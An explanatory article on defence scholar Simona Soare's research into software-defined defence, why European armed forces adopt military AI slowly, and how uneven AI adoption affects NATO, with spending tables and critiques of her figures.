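# Simona Soare on military AI and European defence innovation

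## Simona Soare's career and her idea of software-defined defence

Simona R. Soare is a defence scholar at Lancaster University in England. She studies how armed forces turn software, data and artificial intelligence (AI) into capabilities that troops can use, why European forces are slow to do this, and how unequal progress affects NATO. Much of this work is based on an idea she calls software-defined defence, which means building a force around software and shared data that engineers can update without waiting for the next tank or aircraft.

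### Career

Soare completed her doctorate in international security in 2011 at the National School for Political and Administrative Studies in Bucharest, where she lectured from 2008 to 2015. She also worked as an analyst at the Romanian Ministry of Defence. *United States security policy, transatlantic security, EU-NATO relations*, published by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign-policy think tank, gives the early dates. From 2015 she advised a vice-president of the European Parliament. EU Cyber Direct's *Simona R. Soare* adds that she was the Parliament's delegate in the negotiations over the European Defence Fund, the EU's fund for joint defence research and development. She was at EUISS from 2019 to May 2021 and then became a research fellow at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank on military affairs.

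Profiles differ on her current rank. RUSI's *Dr Simona Soare* lists her as Professor of Strategy and Technology, while Lancaster University's staff page, also titled *Dr Simona Soare*, listed her as a senior lecturer in 2025. The university is the better authority on its own posts, though a later promotion would explain the difference.

She also co-chairs two panels of NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, the alliance's research body. One covers AI adoption and interoperability, the ability of different forces and systems to exchange data and work together. The other covers AI safety and assurance, meaning the testing and evidence that justify confidence in a system. She is a senior associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London, and of the NATO Defence College in Rome.

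### From digital data to software-defined defence

Her subject involves three kinds of buyer. National governments write the requirements, sign the contracts and own nearly all the equipment. NATO sets standards and capability targets so that allied forces can fight together, and it buys a few shared systems of its own. The EU, which commands no forces, funds joint research and development and subsidises some joint purchases.

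The companies that lead in software mostly grew up outside this arrangement. In November 2021 Soare and Fabrice Pothier, a former head of policy planning at NATO, published *Leading edge*, an IISS paper on what drives defence innovation. Her later work cites the paper for the view that governments cannot keep a technological edge if they rely only on their own innovation schemes and the traditional defence industry.

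Soare writes about both digitisation and digitalisation. Digitisation turns analogue information into digital data, as when a clerk scans a paper maintenance log. Digitalisation, which NATO calls digital transformation, rebuilds an organisation's processes, skills and networks around shared digital data, so that an entry in the log triggers an order for the spare part and shows the planner that the vehicle is out of action. An armed force can digitise much of its information while doing very little digitalisation. Soare treats digitalisation as a precondition for AI. In *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU*, Soare (2023) counts fragmented systems and siloed data among the main obstacles to digitalisation.

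Software-defined defence is Soare's account of what a digitalised force would look like. In the IISS report *Software-defined Defence*, Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023) call it an architectural, organisational and operational principle of modern military operations. Armed forces now buy many components as a bundle. A fighter jet, for example, arrives with its own radar, missiles and computer, and with code that runs only on that computer. *Software-defined Defence* proposes separating sensors from weapons, software from hardware, and data from the application that collected it, then connecting them all through a network. A drone's camera could then guide a ship's missile, and engineers could improve the targeting software without changing the hardware.

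### The four foundations

Soare and colleagues start from the claim that, over three to five years, software and the electronics around it advance faster than conventional military hardware. New code can add a function in weeks or months, they argue, while hardware takes about a decade. They name programmes that could issue updates every two weeks, including the Royal Navy's NELSON and the US Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. Software for the electromagnetic spectrum, where forces jam and intercept signals, can change daily and often hourly if needed, according to an interview with a former military official. Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experiments with uncrewed vessels, showed in 2022 that it could release software daily. By comparison, mid-life upgrades to military equipment usually come every 12 to 16 years.

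That contrast is real but less sharp than it looks. The 12 to 16 years cover hardware and software upgrades together, so the figure partly reflects how ministries schedule work rather than how fast hardware can change. The Swedish manufacturer Saab upgrades the software on military aircraft every two years. The two-week cycles, meanwhile, were largely a possibility rather than common practice. In 2021–22, over half of the Pentagon's unclassified major programmes used agile or similar methods, which involve small, frequent releases that users help to shape, but fewer than one in ten of those programmes released software every two to four weeks.

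According to *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, US Navy warships have recently received combat software patches during a deployment. This poses a serious testing dilemma for Soare's argument, because every patch changes the system that testers last approved.

According to the report, one French CSO observation satellite takes over 1,000 high-resolution pictures a day, and human analysts can process at most 5% of them. American Predator and Reaper drones recorded 14 hours of video per mission, and 99% of it went to waste before the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, its AI system for analysing such footage, in 2017. Algorithms can help with this backlog only if they can access the data, which is usually stored in the system that collected it, in that system's own format. Older "network-centric" designs made data fit each network's protocols. Soare and her colleagues want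 networks that carry data in any format to any application that can use it.

A German case shows how far off that can be. During a NATO demonstration in 2019, units of a German armoured brigade could not exchange data because their IT and command systems were incompatible. Above company level, tactical command and control did not work, and soldiers sent reconnaissance data over their own unsecured mobile phones.

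More data does not automatically give a better picture, though. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) warn that war is increasingly a fight against a one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy. An algorithm that processes all thousand of the satellite's pictures, where analysts managed fifty, is still limited to what the satellite photographed. This seems a fair worry about any data-centric force, and better connections between systems do not remove it.

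In the report's account, humans stay central to design. They set the requirements and mission goals, and engineers build the software around what a person can take in. The report cites new fighter cockpits, designed around how much information the pilot can process, and British and French research programmes on human–machine teaming. Another aim is to save labour. A single Reaper takes more than 100 operations and logistics staff to run, and the report anticipates one person directing several machines at once.

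This is the least secure of the four foundations. Soare and colleagues accept that automatic workflows may remove the need for manual control of individual weapons, and also insist that the human is not "out of the loop". Both can be true, but their evidence concerns who designs the system and sets its goals. They offer little evidence on who approves a particular strike, or how much attention a person in charge of several machines can give to each. They concede that machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in data, remains brittle, and that fire-control software needs different treatment from payroll software.

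Finally, software counts as a core weapon capability, so designers should plan for it from the start, not add it at the end. According to the report, software performed 8% of the F-4's functions in 1960, 45% of the F-16's in 1982 and 80% of the F-22's in 2000. Yet it makes up only 1–2% of the cost of major American aircraft, ship and helicopter programmes. Most programmes follow a "waterfall" model, in which requirements, design, execution, testing and release come in strict order. The software tends to arrive late, as custom code for custom hardware. Changing the code means changing the hardware too, so improvements wait for the mid-life upgrade.

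The alternative the authors describe resembles a smartphone. A common software platform runs across a family of vehicles or aircraft, and new applications plug into it through standard interfaces. The US Navy took a step in this direction in 2020, when it began developing a common core for its Aegis combat system, but such cases were rare in 2023.

The report also measures growth in lines of code, but its figures need correcting. It gives the F-22's avionics 1,700 lines and the F-35's 24,000, a 14-fold rise. Both figures appear to be in thousands. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the F-35's total at over 24 million lines in *Joint Strike Fighter*. Only 9.5 million of those were on board the aircraft, about three times as many as on the F-22. The 14-fold ratio therefore seems to compare all the F-35's software, including ground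 systems, with the F-22's avionics alone, and threefold is the fairer comparison. Line counts are also a weak measure of military worth, since a 2020 Mercedes S-Class has over 30 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon not prepared for software updates at the speed of war* (2022).

### The F-22 and the F-35

The same two jets are the report's main example of the problems that arise when each machine has its own communications. The F-22 and the F-35 use incompatible data links, so they cannot share information with each other. The US Air Force wanted both in its Advanced Battle Management System, a planned network of aircraft, sensors and command posts. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) describes the intended solution, a communications system on the KC-46 refuelling tanker that would connect either jet to the network by relaying its sensor data to commanders on the ground.

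Soare and colleagues write that trouble with data sharing delayed the network significantly and cost an additional 600 million dollars by the end of 2022, with nothing delivered to users. They say dropping the F-22 was then the only feasible short-term solution. They cite the GAO audit for the cost, but according to the audit, nearly 600 million dollars was the total the Air Force had allocated to the network so far, not an extra cost of incompatible jets. GAO attributed the lack of results partly to changes in planning and management, and the programme was on its third change of leadership structure since 2018.

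The tanker prototype ran almost a year late, and officials blamed technical problems that included the F-35's data links. Officials told GAO that they left the F-22 out of the first prototype partly because it will have a smaller role in the future force, and that they might connect it later. Defense News reported in *F-22 cut from US Air Force data sharing prototype* (2023) that the Air Force was by then asking to retire some of its F-22s.

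The example is less dramatic without the 600 million dollars, but it still supports the point about design. GAO attributed the incompatibility partly to the Pentagon's practice of designing, developing and acquiring communications systems separately with each aircraft. It also found that the department had historically prioritized the capabilities of individual systems over connections between them, which Soare wants to change.

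The Advanced Battle Management System also complicates her argument. The IISS report lists it among the programmes with the potential for two-week updates, but in January 2023 it had yet to deliver any capability. One of its projects, a cloud-based command system for North American air defence, did work in small increments. GAO examined three of that project's releases and found that they had moved software to the cloud, tested it and collected users' reactions, but had not given commanders anything new to use.

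### American relatives and an objection

Soare and her colleagues cite similar American work. In September 2022 Nand Mulchandani and John Shanahan, both former leaders of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, published *Software-Defined Warfare* with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They compare hardware to a low-margin commodity and imagine a "TankOS", a "FighterOS" and a "ShipOS", modelled on Apple's operating systems. The IISS report borrows the image but concludes that nothing of the kind is on the horizon. In December 2022 Jason Weiss and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, focused on acquisition. According to Breaking Defense's summary, they argued that a bureaucracy that grew up around industrial-age hardware struggles to get software working.

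The IISS report mainly adds breadth. The American papers address one defence department, while Soare and her colleagues compare five countries (China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) and consider whether allies can still exchange data when one of them moves ahead. They also give hardware more weight than the American papers do, and reject any ranking of software above it. American thinking has since moved closer to that position. An Atlantic Council report of March 2025, which drew on more than 60 interviews, also stressed having enough systems, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's software-hardware tug of war* (2025). The breadth makes Soare's version harder to test, because its four foundations give reformers a direction but don't specify when a force counts as software-defined.

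*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) raises a more basic objection to military AI optimists in general, about what AI can contribute to command. It distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. Induction generalises from many past cases, and the paper holds that this is all machine learning does. Abduction works from a few incomplete clues to the explanation that fits them best. A commander who sees enemy trucks leaving a town at night, for example, has to decide whether this is a retreat, a resupply run or a trick, and past convoys may not settle it. The paper argues that war demands abduction and that induction cannot replace it, however much data or computing power is available.

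If that is right, it damages only part of Soare's case, the promise in her report of "decision-advantage" from real-time data and predictive insights. Compatible data links, frequent patches and early attention to code are worth having even if algorithms never advise generals, and the trouble with the F-22 and the F-35 did not involve machine learning.

The objection is also dated because it rests on a definition of "machine learning" as narrow AI, systems that each do one task. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* notes that AI assistants can now generate operational plans in hours. It is hard to argue that such systems cannot, in principle, weigh rival explanations. Tests and exercises can answer the narrower question of whether their judgement holds up against an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

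## Why European armed forces adopt AI slowly

Most European armed forces have more basic problems to solve before they can find out how well AI advises commanders. In Soare's account, these include data that algorithms cannot access and difficulties in buying, delivering and spreading the technology that laboratories develop. Her fullest treatment is a 2023 paper on digitalisation in NATO and the EU, which draws on budget documents, audits, and interviews with officials and companies.

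### Siloed data and old systems

European armed forces run thousands of digital systems. For three decades, Soare writes, they have built these as self-contained units, each with its own data. Sharing rules make this worse because, by default, people receive only the information their task requires ("need to know"). Successive upgrades have helped one navy exchange data with another, but little passes between the army, navy and air force of a single country. Many forces still log the readiness of troops and equipment by hand. When EU governments set out to jointly buy ammunition to replace what they had given Ukraine, they struggled to report their stocks quickly.

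The German brigade that fell back on personal mobile phones in 2019 had the same problem in the field. Data sent by personal phone doesn't reach a shared database, so an AI tool would have helped little until the brigade's command systems could exchange data.

Legacy systems (older equipment or software still in service but hard to connect or update) slow the repair. In 2023 the UK was trying to integrate or replace over 2,000 systems and applications, from office IT to ships and satellites, many of them obsolete or nearly so. A 2021 audit of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, found obsolete IT and missing links between information systems. The auditors concluded that repeated delays in modernisation had exposed NATO to "an unacceptable level of operational risk". Soare adds that some European states went a decade or longer without security-critical updates to key systems,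 though she cites only one interview with a company representative for this.

In *Digital Divide?*, a 2020 brief for EUISS, Soare argued that AI is easier and faster to add to an F-35 than to the older F-16, because the F-35 has an open architecture and the F-16 was not designed for a digital environment. An open architecture has standard interfaces that new software can plug into. On an older jet, a new function can require new hardware and another round of testing.

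A single company developed and made the mission computers for the Harrier, F/A-18 and Growler, and according to Soare and colleagues that dependence led to just three software releases in ten years. The F-35 isn't easy to upgrade either. One current package of new hardware and software for it will reportedly cost over 4.6 billion dollars by 2029. The F-16, meanwhile, has stayed in service largely because of software upgrades. The F-35 and F-16 differ in the cost and delay of upgrading, but an aircraft's age doesn't rule out adding AI.

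### From concept to delivery

According to Soare's interviews, developing the concept for a digital capability in Europe takes two to three years on average. Procurement "can double or triple the initial concept-development phase", and delivery then takes another three to four years, or longer for some clients. The quoted phrase could mean that procurement alone lasts two or three times as long as concept development, or that the two phases together do.

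| Stage | Years if concept and procurement together take two to three times the concept phase | Years if procurement alone takes two to three times the concept phase |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Procurement | 2–6 | 4–9 |
| Delivery | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Total | 7–13 | 9–16 |

Soare puts the total at "at least a decade". This fits the longer reading better, because under the shorter one a project could finish in seven years.

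NATO treats 2030 as its first major milestone for the digital capabilities it wants for multi-domain operations, which combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces through shared data. A project that began concept work in August 2023 would arrive between 2030 and 2036 on the shorter reading, and between 2032 and 2039 on the longer one. These dates support Soare's forecast that NATO would probably miss its milestones without major change, although some of the planned capabilities could still be ready on time if their projects were already under way in 2023.

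Much of the timetable comes from companies that sell to defence ministries, and these companies have their own reasons to blame procurement. But the head of the German armed forces, General Carsten Breuer, also said in July 2023 that procurement was not fit for the pace of innovation. Soare's comparison with civilian industry is weaker. She writes that digital transformation there takes under two years on average, but her source is a newspaper article about small businesses, which don't have to certify software that controls weapons. Ukraine is a more relevant comparison. An idea there can reach the battlefield in weeks, and some solutions work for only a few weeks before the enemy adapts. The UK promised in 2023 to limit digital programmes to three years. Soare found this unambitious, though it would cut even the shortest total in the table by more than half.

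Armed forces can also build a prototype quickly and never put it into wide use. The Pentagon's Project Maven went from prototype to its first round of upgrades in under three years, when the average American acquisition took 7.5. Soare warns in the EUISS brief that such timelines are misleading because they usually end with limited use by the unit that ran the trial. The harder step is crossing the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a purchased, widely used capability. Wider use requires a purchasing budget, certification, training and connections to the old systems that the trial could avoid. She quotes a RAND study's advice that the Pentagon should expect some AI investments to take five to 15 years to become products.

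It is hard to tell how many European projects reach the armed forces. France's Defence Innovation Agency had committed 1.4 billion euros to 454 projects since 2018, and in early 2023 Soare and colleagues found no public data suggesting that any had moved into the armed forces, though this doesn't prove that they failed. Newer firms could win large orders. In October 2022 France awarded one of them, Preligens, a contract worth 240 million euros for AI analysis of electromagnetic signals. Small grants are a more visible obstacle. In AI competitions, British, French and German defence agencies generally offered about 50,000 euros in the first round and 150,000 to 250,000 later, while American awards ran from 275,000 to 10.4 million dollars. A grant of 250,000 euros might fund a demonstration, but it would not cover military certification.

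### What the spending figures can bear

Soare's 2023 paper also estimates what governments spend each year on digital capabilities for defence, including office IT and cyber security.

| Country | Estimated digital spending, 2022–23 (billion US dollars) | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.3 | 8.3% |
| France | 2.8–3.2 | 6.0–6.8% |
| Netherlands | 0.6–1.1 | 3.6–6.0% |
| Germany | 1.1–1.4 | 2.0–2.6% |
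| Italy | 0.2–0.5 | 0.9–1.8% |
| Spain | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| United States | 55.2 | 6.8% |

The six European countries together spend 10 to 12 billion dollars, about a fifth of the American figure, and the UK accounts for roughly half of the European total.

Soare warns that the budget categories are not comparable across countries. European states don't report IT, software and digital services as separate budget lines. France, Italy and Spain separate investment in digital systems from maintenance, but it can be unclear whether other countries' figures also include maintenance and the cost of retiring old systems.

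The warning matters most for the UK and Germany. Soare and colleagues date the British figure, 4.4 billion pounds, to 2021–22 and report that 47% of it went on upgrading and replacing three core IT systems. The UK's share, the highest in the table, therefore partly reflects how much old equipment it had to replace. The German figure leaves out the special defence fund that Berlin announced in 2022, which included 21 billion euros for digitalisation over about a decade. Spread evenly, that would add 2.1 billion euros a year and lift Germany above France in absolute terms. If Berlin spends the money as planned, Germany's low position is largely a result of what the table excludes.

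Unrecorded spending is a less plausible explanation for Spain's low share. The accounts would have to omit more than nine-tenths of Spanish digital spending for Spain's true share to match France's.

More money would solve only part of the problem. Soare and colleagues think institutions have limited capacity to absorb new funds quickly. In 2022, the French defence ministry left over 100 million euros of its budget for innovation and emerging technologies unspent.

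According to Soare's 2020 figures, the EU attracted 8% of the world's private equity investment in AI, but most of that went to the UK, which had just left. Without the UK, the share might be about 4%, similar to Israel's. She cited an estimate that closing Europe's digital and capability gaps would cost 30 to 50 billion dollars a year for a decade, more than EU members' combined annual spending on defence research and development. The European Commission had pledged 20 billion euros a year for AI, but this was mainly a civilian effort. In later work, Soare attributed only about one billion euros a year of it to the EU's own Digital Europe and Horizon Europe programmes.

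### Scarce skills and separate national projects

According to an internal assessment, NATO needs at least 10% of its workforce to be digitally literate by 2030, five times the level when Soare wrote in 2023, which implies about 2% then. Training specialists would solve only part of the problem. Soare and colleagues also found political and military leaders "fundamentally uncomfortable" with giving soldiers a say in what software does, as agile development does. Germany's Cyber Innovation Hub, a small unit that works with start-ups, produced AI travel and health applications in six months or less, but German procurement and certification would probably prevent a combat application from moving that fast.

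Skills and money are also concentrated in a few countries. In 2020 Soare reported that seven of the EU's 27 members accounted for 90% of European defence AI research and development. This is partly to be expected, because a few large countries dominate European defence spending.

In *European Military AI* (2023), a chapter subtitled "Why Regional Approaches Are Lagging Behind", Soare describes the United States and China as leading a race to adopt military AI. She writes that Europe is often underestimated or cast as a "third way", and that it faces both an investment lag and a dependency. She had given reasons for the lag in *European Defence and AI* (2021), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. European forces mostly used AI to improve what they already had. France's SCORPION programme for army vehicles and the German–Dutch TEN programme for battlefield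 networks both included AI, but both were upgrades of programmes at least a decade old.

France was the only EU member with a dedicated AI strategy for defence at the time. By 2019, joint spending on defence research and technology had fallen to about 31% of its 2007 level, even as governments bought more equipment. Soare concluded that Europeans preferred buying finished products to developing them together. According to her 2020 brief, the few AI projects under Permanent Structured Cooperation, the EU framework for joint defence work, had no delivery deadline.

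### Would AI make Europe more independent?

EU leaders hope home-grown AI will serve "strategic autonomy", the capacity to act alone when necessary and with partners wherever possible. In *Algorithmic Power?* (2023), a chapter in a Routledge book on AI and conflict in cyberspace, Soare calls the adoption of AI in defence a "distraction" from that goal.

Soare's first explanation is that the EU had no common strategy for turning AI into a military advantage. Its political bodies wanted to restrict autonomous weapons, while its military staff worked on digitalisation without clear direction. Member states also lacked more basic capabilities. In 2021 several of them backed an EU "first entry" force of 5,000 troops, which she notes was smaller than the American contingent that secured Kabul airport that August.

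AI also can't make EU governments agree. Even if an algorithm revealed a pattern in Russian or Chinese behaviour, they would still want different responses to it. Majority voting might speed up a decision, but it would raise new disputes about whose data and algorithms to trust. Finally, Soare argues that outside forces such as foreign suppliers, private technology companies and US-China rivalry limit Europe's freedom whatever technology it develops.

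The argument about agreement is the most persuasive because better software would not weaken it. Governments could close the gaps in strategy and capabilities, and Soare partly allows for this by making her verdict conditional on the EU's political and military levels failing to converge. She also accepts that European-made AI could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which is one of the four dimensions of autonomy in her analysis. "Premature" would fit her evidence better than "distraction". The chapter does not contradict her calls elsewhere for faster adoption, since a national army can benefit from AI even if the EU becomes no more independent.

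### Leapfrogging or following

In 2020 Soare was more hopeful about Europe's late start. She wrote in the EUISS brief that Europeans had "less legacy software to replace" and more equipment still in development, so they could build AI in from the start and skip ahead. By 2023 she was describing obsolete systems across the continent. She also criticised NATO and the EU for seeming resigned to a "fast-follower" approach, in which they respond to a digital revolution while others write its rules.

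These positions are partly compatible, because a force can have less old software than the Americans and still find it very hard to replace. Soare's evidence had also changed. The damning NATO audit dates from 2021, and in interviews between 2021 and 2023, EU officials discussing a classified survey from 2018 and 2019 told her they considered the level of digitalisation across European forces "not convincing". But the 2020 brief had already described allied equipment as a mix of new and legacy systems that produced fragmented data, so the leapfrog argument was optimistic even given what she knew then.

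Adoption also depended on how governments designed new equipment, because even a new jet would be hard to update if its software were closed. In early 2023, Soare and colleagues could not tell whether the AI for FCAS, the planned Franco-German combat aircraft system, would run on an open platform, because talks over intellectual property were difficult.

Armed forces that follow others can copy what worked and skip what failed, but this advantage shrinks if each project takes a decade. The long timetable Soare describes is therefore a stronger objection to Europe's approach than the fact that someone else went first.

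### Funding and national programmes since 2025

Recent EU funding addresses some of these faults. The Commission awarded nearly €1 billion to 62 projects in the 2024 round of the European Defence Fund, according to the law firm CMS, and in April 2026 it announced €1.07 billion for 57 more from the 2025 round. One of the selected projects, CMS notes, is developing a swarm of ten drones, and another uses AI to analyse satellite imagery. The fund's 2026 calls received 612 proposals, 49% more than in 2025, after a 38% rise the year before (*EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

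The European Defence Fund's budget, 1.006 billion euros in 2026, has not kept up with the number of proposals. Based on the growth in proposals, the fund backed an estimated one in five in 2024 and one in seven in 2025. If it picks a similar number of projects in 2026, the rate will be about one in ten. Europe doesn't seem short of companies willing to do joint defence research. The process is also still slow. The Commission began signing grant agreements for the 2024 round only in December 2025.

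Some of the new money is meant for later stages of development. Half of the 2026 budget is for major defence capabilities, and several topics should turn the results of earlier projects into prototypes, the stage at which the valley of death begins. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) describes a separate call for scaling up, worth 100 million euros, or a tenth of the fund's annual budget. Governments are also coordinating more. Singsit (2026), in *EU Council approves five joint defence projects for EDIP funding*, reports that five cross-border projects became eligible in September for money from the European Defence Industry Programme, though they are still some distance from signed orders. According to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, has conceded that Europe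 is "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China, while stressing that spending is rising radically.

RUSI's *European Digital Defence Priorities in an Uncertain World* is the best check on the national side of Soare's diagnosis. In it, Noah Sylvia compares the UK, France, Germany, Poland and Spain, and finds a widespread lack of digital skills in all five, made worse by the gap between public and private pay. British forces have some advanced capabilities but struggle to integrate and scale them. Germany has mature office systems but still finds it difficult to integrate systems across its armed forces, years after the brigade's trouble with its command systems. Poland is buying F-35s and other modern equipment without a digital strategy for the whole defence organisation, so its forces may not be organised to use the new software that the aircraft can easily accept.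 Spain lags behind the other four, as it did in Soare's spending table.

France, which has succeeded in scaling up digital systems, does not fully fit Soare's account. Sylvia links its more efficient delivery to a willingness to accept 70–80% of the desired capability instead of waiting for perfection. He recommends that governments moderate their ambitions and focus on measurable, achievable objectives. Soare, by contrast, complained in 2023 that European digitalisation was "too incremental" and lacked the scope to transform defence in time.

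The French results support Sylvia's view of how to run a programme, and releasing an imperfect system early is close to the software practice that Soare herself recommends. Soare's worry about scope still applies to the programmes' combined effect. France's preference for domestic solutions makes it harder for French systems to work with allied ones, so a country can meet its own targets and still add to the fragmentation. To avoid this, a narrow goal would have to include data exchange with at least one ally, which a joint exercise could test.

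## What unequal AI adoption does to NATO, and the rules she proposes

Slow and uneven adoption of AI matters more because NATO's members plan to fight together, and most of them rely for protection on the United States, the ally furthest ahead. *Digital Divide?*, Soare's 2020 brief for EUISS, examines what this could do to the alliance. She was responding to the Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy, in which the Pentagon promised to work with allies, though the unclassified summary mentioned neither NATO nor the Europeans.

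She thought unequal AI adoption could make smaller allies more dependent, weaken the case for keeping American troops in Europe, and slow joint decisions, which might pull Europeans into a war they had not chosen. Her evidence for these outcomes is uneven.

### Dependence on the leading allies

Soare's argument about dependence starts from a well-supported premise, that allied forces run a mix of old and new systems with incompatible data. Her later work on digitalisation shows this in detail. She then reasons by analogy with cyber operations, where only a few allies built advanced capabilities. With AI, a few would again field advanced systems across the full range of military tasks. The others would buy simpler AI to stay relatively interoperable, or specialise in a useful niche. They would then depend on the leaders for joint decisions and operations, for developing new equipment, and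 for "counter-AI", the means of defeating an enemy's AI.

Soare cites no source for the cyber precedent or for the claim that dependence would follow, but the inference is plausible. A small ally that cannot analyse drone footage quickly will get its list of likely targets from an ally that can, and will have little means of checking it. Part of this dependence is old, though, since smaller allies relied on American satellites long before AI. A small ally that specialises can also reverse the dependence. If it has the alliance's best software for finding sea mines, larger navies will depend on it.

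The worry persists in *NATO in the Technopolar World* (2026), in which the Turkish think tank SETA treats technological asymmetry as a challenge to the alliance's cohesion. Chips have since added a form of dependence that Soare did not discuss in 2020. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) describe the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers for access to American AI chips. Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members and several of them among Washington's keenest supporters, would have faced stricter licensing than some other EU countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before the stricter licensing applied.

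NATO itself now has an American AI system, Palantir's Maven. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a comment from the Japanese think tank JIIA, lists it among the military AI now moving into active use. Soare argued in 2020 that inequality between allies and dependence rise together. Maven complicates that argument, because if every ally can consult the same analysis, the differences between them shrink while their common dependence on one American supplier grows.

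### Fewer American troops

Soare argues that AI could give US forces in Europe a better picture of the battlefield, communications that survive an attack, sturdier supply lines and more mobile small units. But a large garrison is harder to justify if AI makes a battalion easier to defend and supply, particularly when politicians in Washington already want to bring troops home, move forces to Asia and save money. She even writes that a large presence would then be "strategically and financially untenable".

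Allies might find the smaller presence less reassuring. American soldiers in the Baltic states act as a tripwire, because an attack there would probably kill some of them and bring the United States into the war. Soare doubts that automated warehouses of American equipment, or automated systems that rotate through Europe, would reassure allies as much as "boots on the ground" do.

She cites a Pew survey for the claim that nearly every European ally expects the United States to defend it. She cites a RAND study on deterrence and "thinking machines" for the effects of AI, which she concedes "we do not yet fully understand." The link between better units and fewer troops is her own inference, but the Pentagon could just as well keep the same number of soldiers and make them stronger. The tripwire argument counts against part of her case, because a battalion works as a tripwire whether or not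 a larger force stands behind it. Her worry is most convincing where machines replace soldiers altogether.

### Slow decisions and unintended wars

NATO decides by consensus. An ally with better AI will often know more than the others, and sooner. The others may want to see the evidence before they agree to act. Soare argues that this could hinder rapid decisions and encourage Washington to act alone. Europeans would then face a higher risk of "entanglement in an unintended US conflict".

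She cites Valášek's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances* (2017), a short commentary for Carnegie Europe, on how unequal adoption affects decisions. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a journal article, expressed the same concern, warning that official calls for allied cooperation on AI overlooked important questions about how hard it would be.

Her examples of American unilateralism are the withdrawal from Syria and the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Both strained relations with allies, but she offers no evidence that unequal AI adoption contributed to either, and it is hard to see how better shared data would have changed them. She also largely leaves unexplained how unilateral action would entangle allies. It might happen through bases. If American systems in Germany supported a strike elsewhere, the victim could retaliate against Germany, whose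 government might have known little about the operation.

Unequal AI adoption could also speed up decisions. An ally that can process the evidence in minutes can share the result with the others, if its secrecy rules allow it and they trust the result. The delay Soare fears therefore depends at least as much on how allies share information as on who has the best algorithms.

### Different views of China

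Soare also describes how the United States and Europe disagreed about the threat. In its strategy, the Pentagon cited China, and to a lesser extent Russia, as the reason to move quickly on AI, and Washington believed it had limited time before Beijing reached parity. Europeans, except perhaps the French, saw AI mainly as an issue of economic competitiveness. They could project little military power into the Indo-Pacific, and neither the EU nor NATO was then prepared to call China a threat.

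ECFR's *Artificial divide*, published in the months after the 2020 American election, reached a similar conclusion. Very few of the 21 AI strategies that EU members had published or drafted dealt with geopolitics, and Europeans measured themselves mainly against the United States. Soare reports similar public attitudes in *Algorithmic Power?*, a chapter in Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace*. In the surveys she cites, 54% of Europeans worried about depending on Chinese digital technology and 50% about depending on American technology.

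Soare uses 2019 data from the Carnegie Endowment and NATO to report that 34% of NATO members (about ten of the 29 at the time) and 48% of NATO's partner countries used Chinese AI-enabled surveillance technology. Some countries were beginning to run American and Chinese systems at the same time. She adds that allies never used Soviet or Russian security technology to this extent, apart from cases such as Turkey's purchase of Russian air defences and the Soviet-era equipment still in some arsenals.

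These figures count countries, so they don't show how much Chinese technology each one used or whether any of it was connected to a military network. A camera system at a port that handles allied tanks would matter to NATO, while one in a shopping district probably would not. Soare infers the danger from the spread of the technology, which the figures do establish.

The contrast between American urgency and European hesitation is also less clear now. Calcara and Meyers still find no unified EU position on China in 2026, and note that Washington is far more willing to treat China openly as a threat. But they also describe disagreement within the US administration. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. In December the president said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee.

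Soare looked for transatlantic common ground in *Turning the Tide*, a book she edited for EUISS in October 2020. It focused on less studied parts of the relationship, including its military and democratic foundations and new forums for cooperation, rather than the quarrels over China, Russia and Iran.

### Brittle systems and escalation

Soare doesn't take for granted that the leaders' AI works. She lists fragile technology, bias, opacity, a shortage of skills and a lack of trust among the obstacles facing the Pentagon. A fragile system performs well in situations that resemble its training data but can fail badly in others. An opaque one gives an answer without reasons that its operator can check. In 2020 the Pentagon was concentrating on areas where mistakes do less harm, such as logistics and predicting when a helicopter would need repair.

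She adds that the Pentagon did not understand how these systems affect deterrence, escalation and strategic stability. Unequal adoption could make this worse. If an American system misclassified a Russian exercise as preparation for an attack, allies without the data or tools to examine it would struggle to catch the mistake.

Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) partly supports Soare's concern. It finds that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. On this view, operators' training and time to think matter as much as the algorithm's quality.

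### Who writes the rules

Soare wants the allies to agree on a common approach to governing AI, with shared standards, ethical rules and clear measures of interoperability. She also wants a solid framework for testing and certifying AI systems. Standards would let one ally's software read another's data, and the measures would show whether it does so in practice. The brief doesn't propose specific measures, but one could be how long two allies' systems take to exchange a target's position.

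She also wants Europeans to help write the rules for using AI in operations, and calls the importance of this "difficult to overestimate". Such rules might specify, for instance, what US forces must tell a host government before running a targeting system from its territory.

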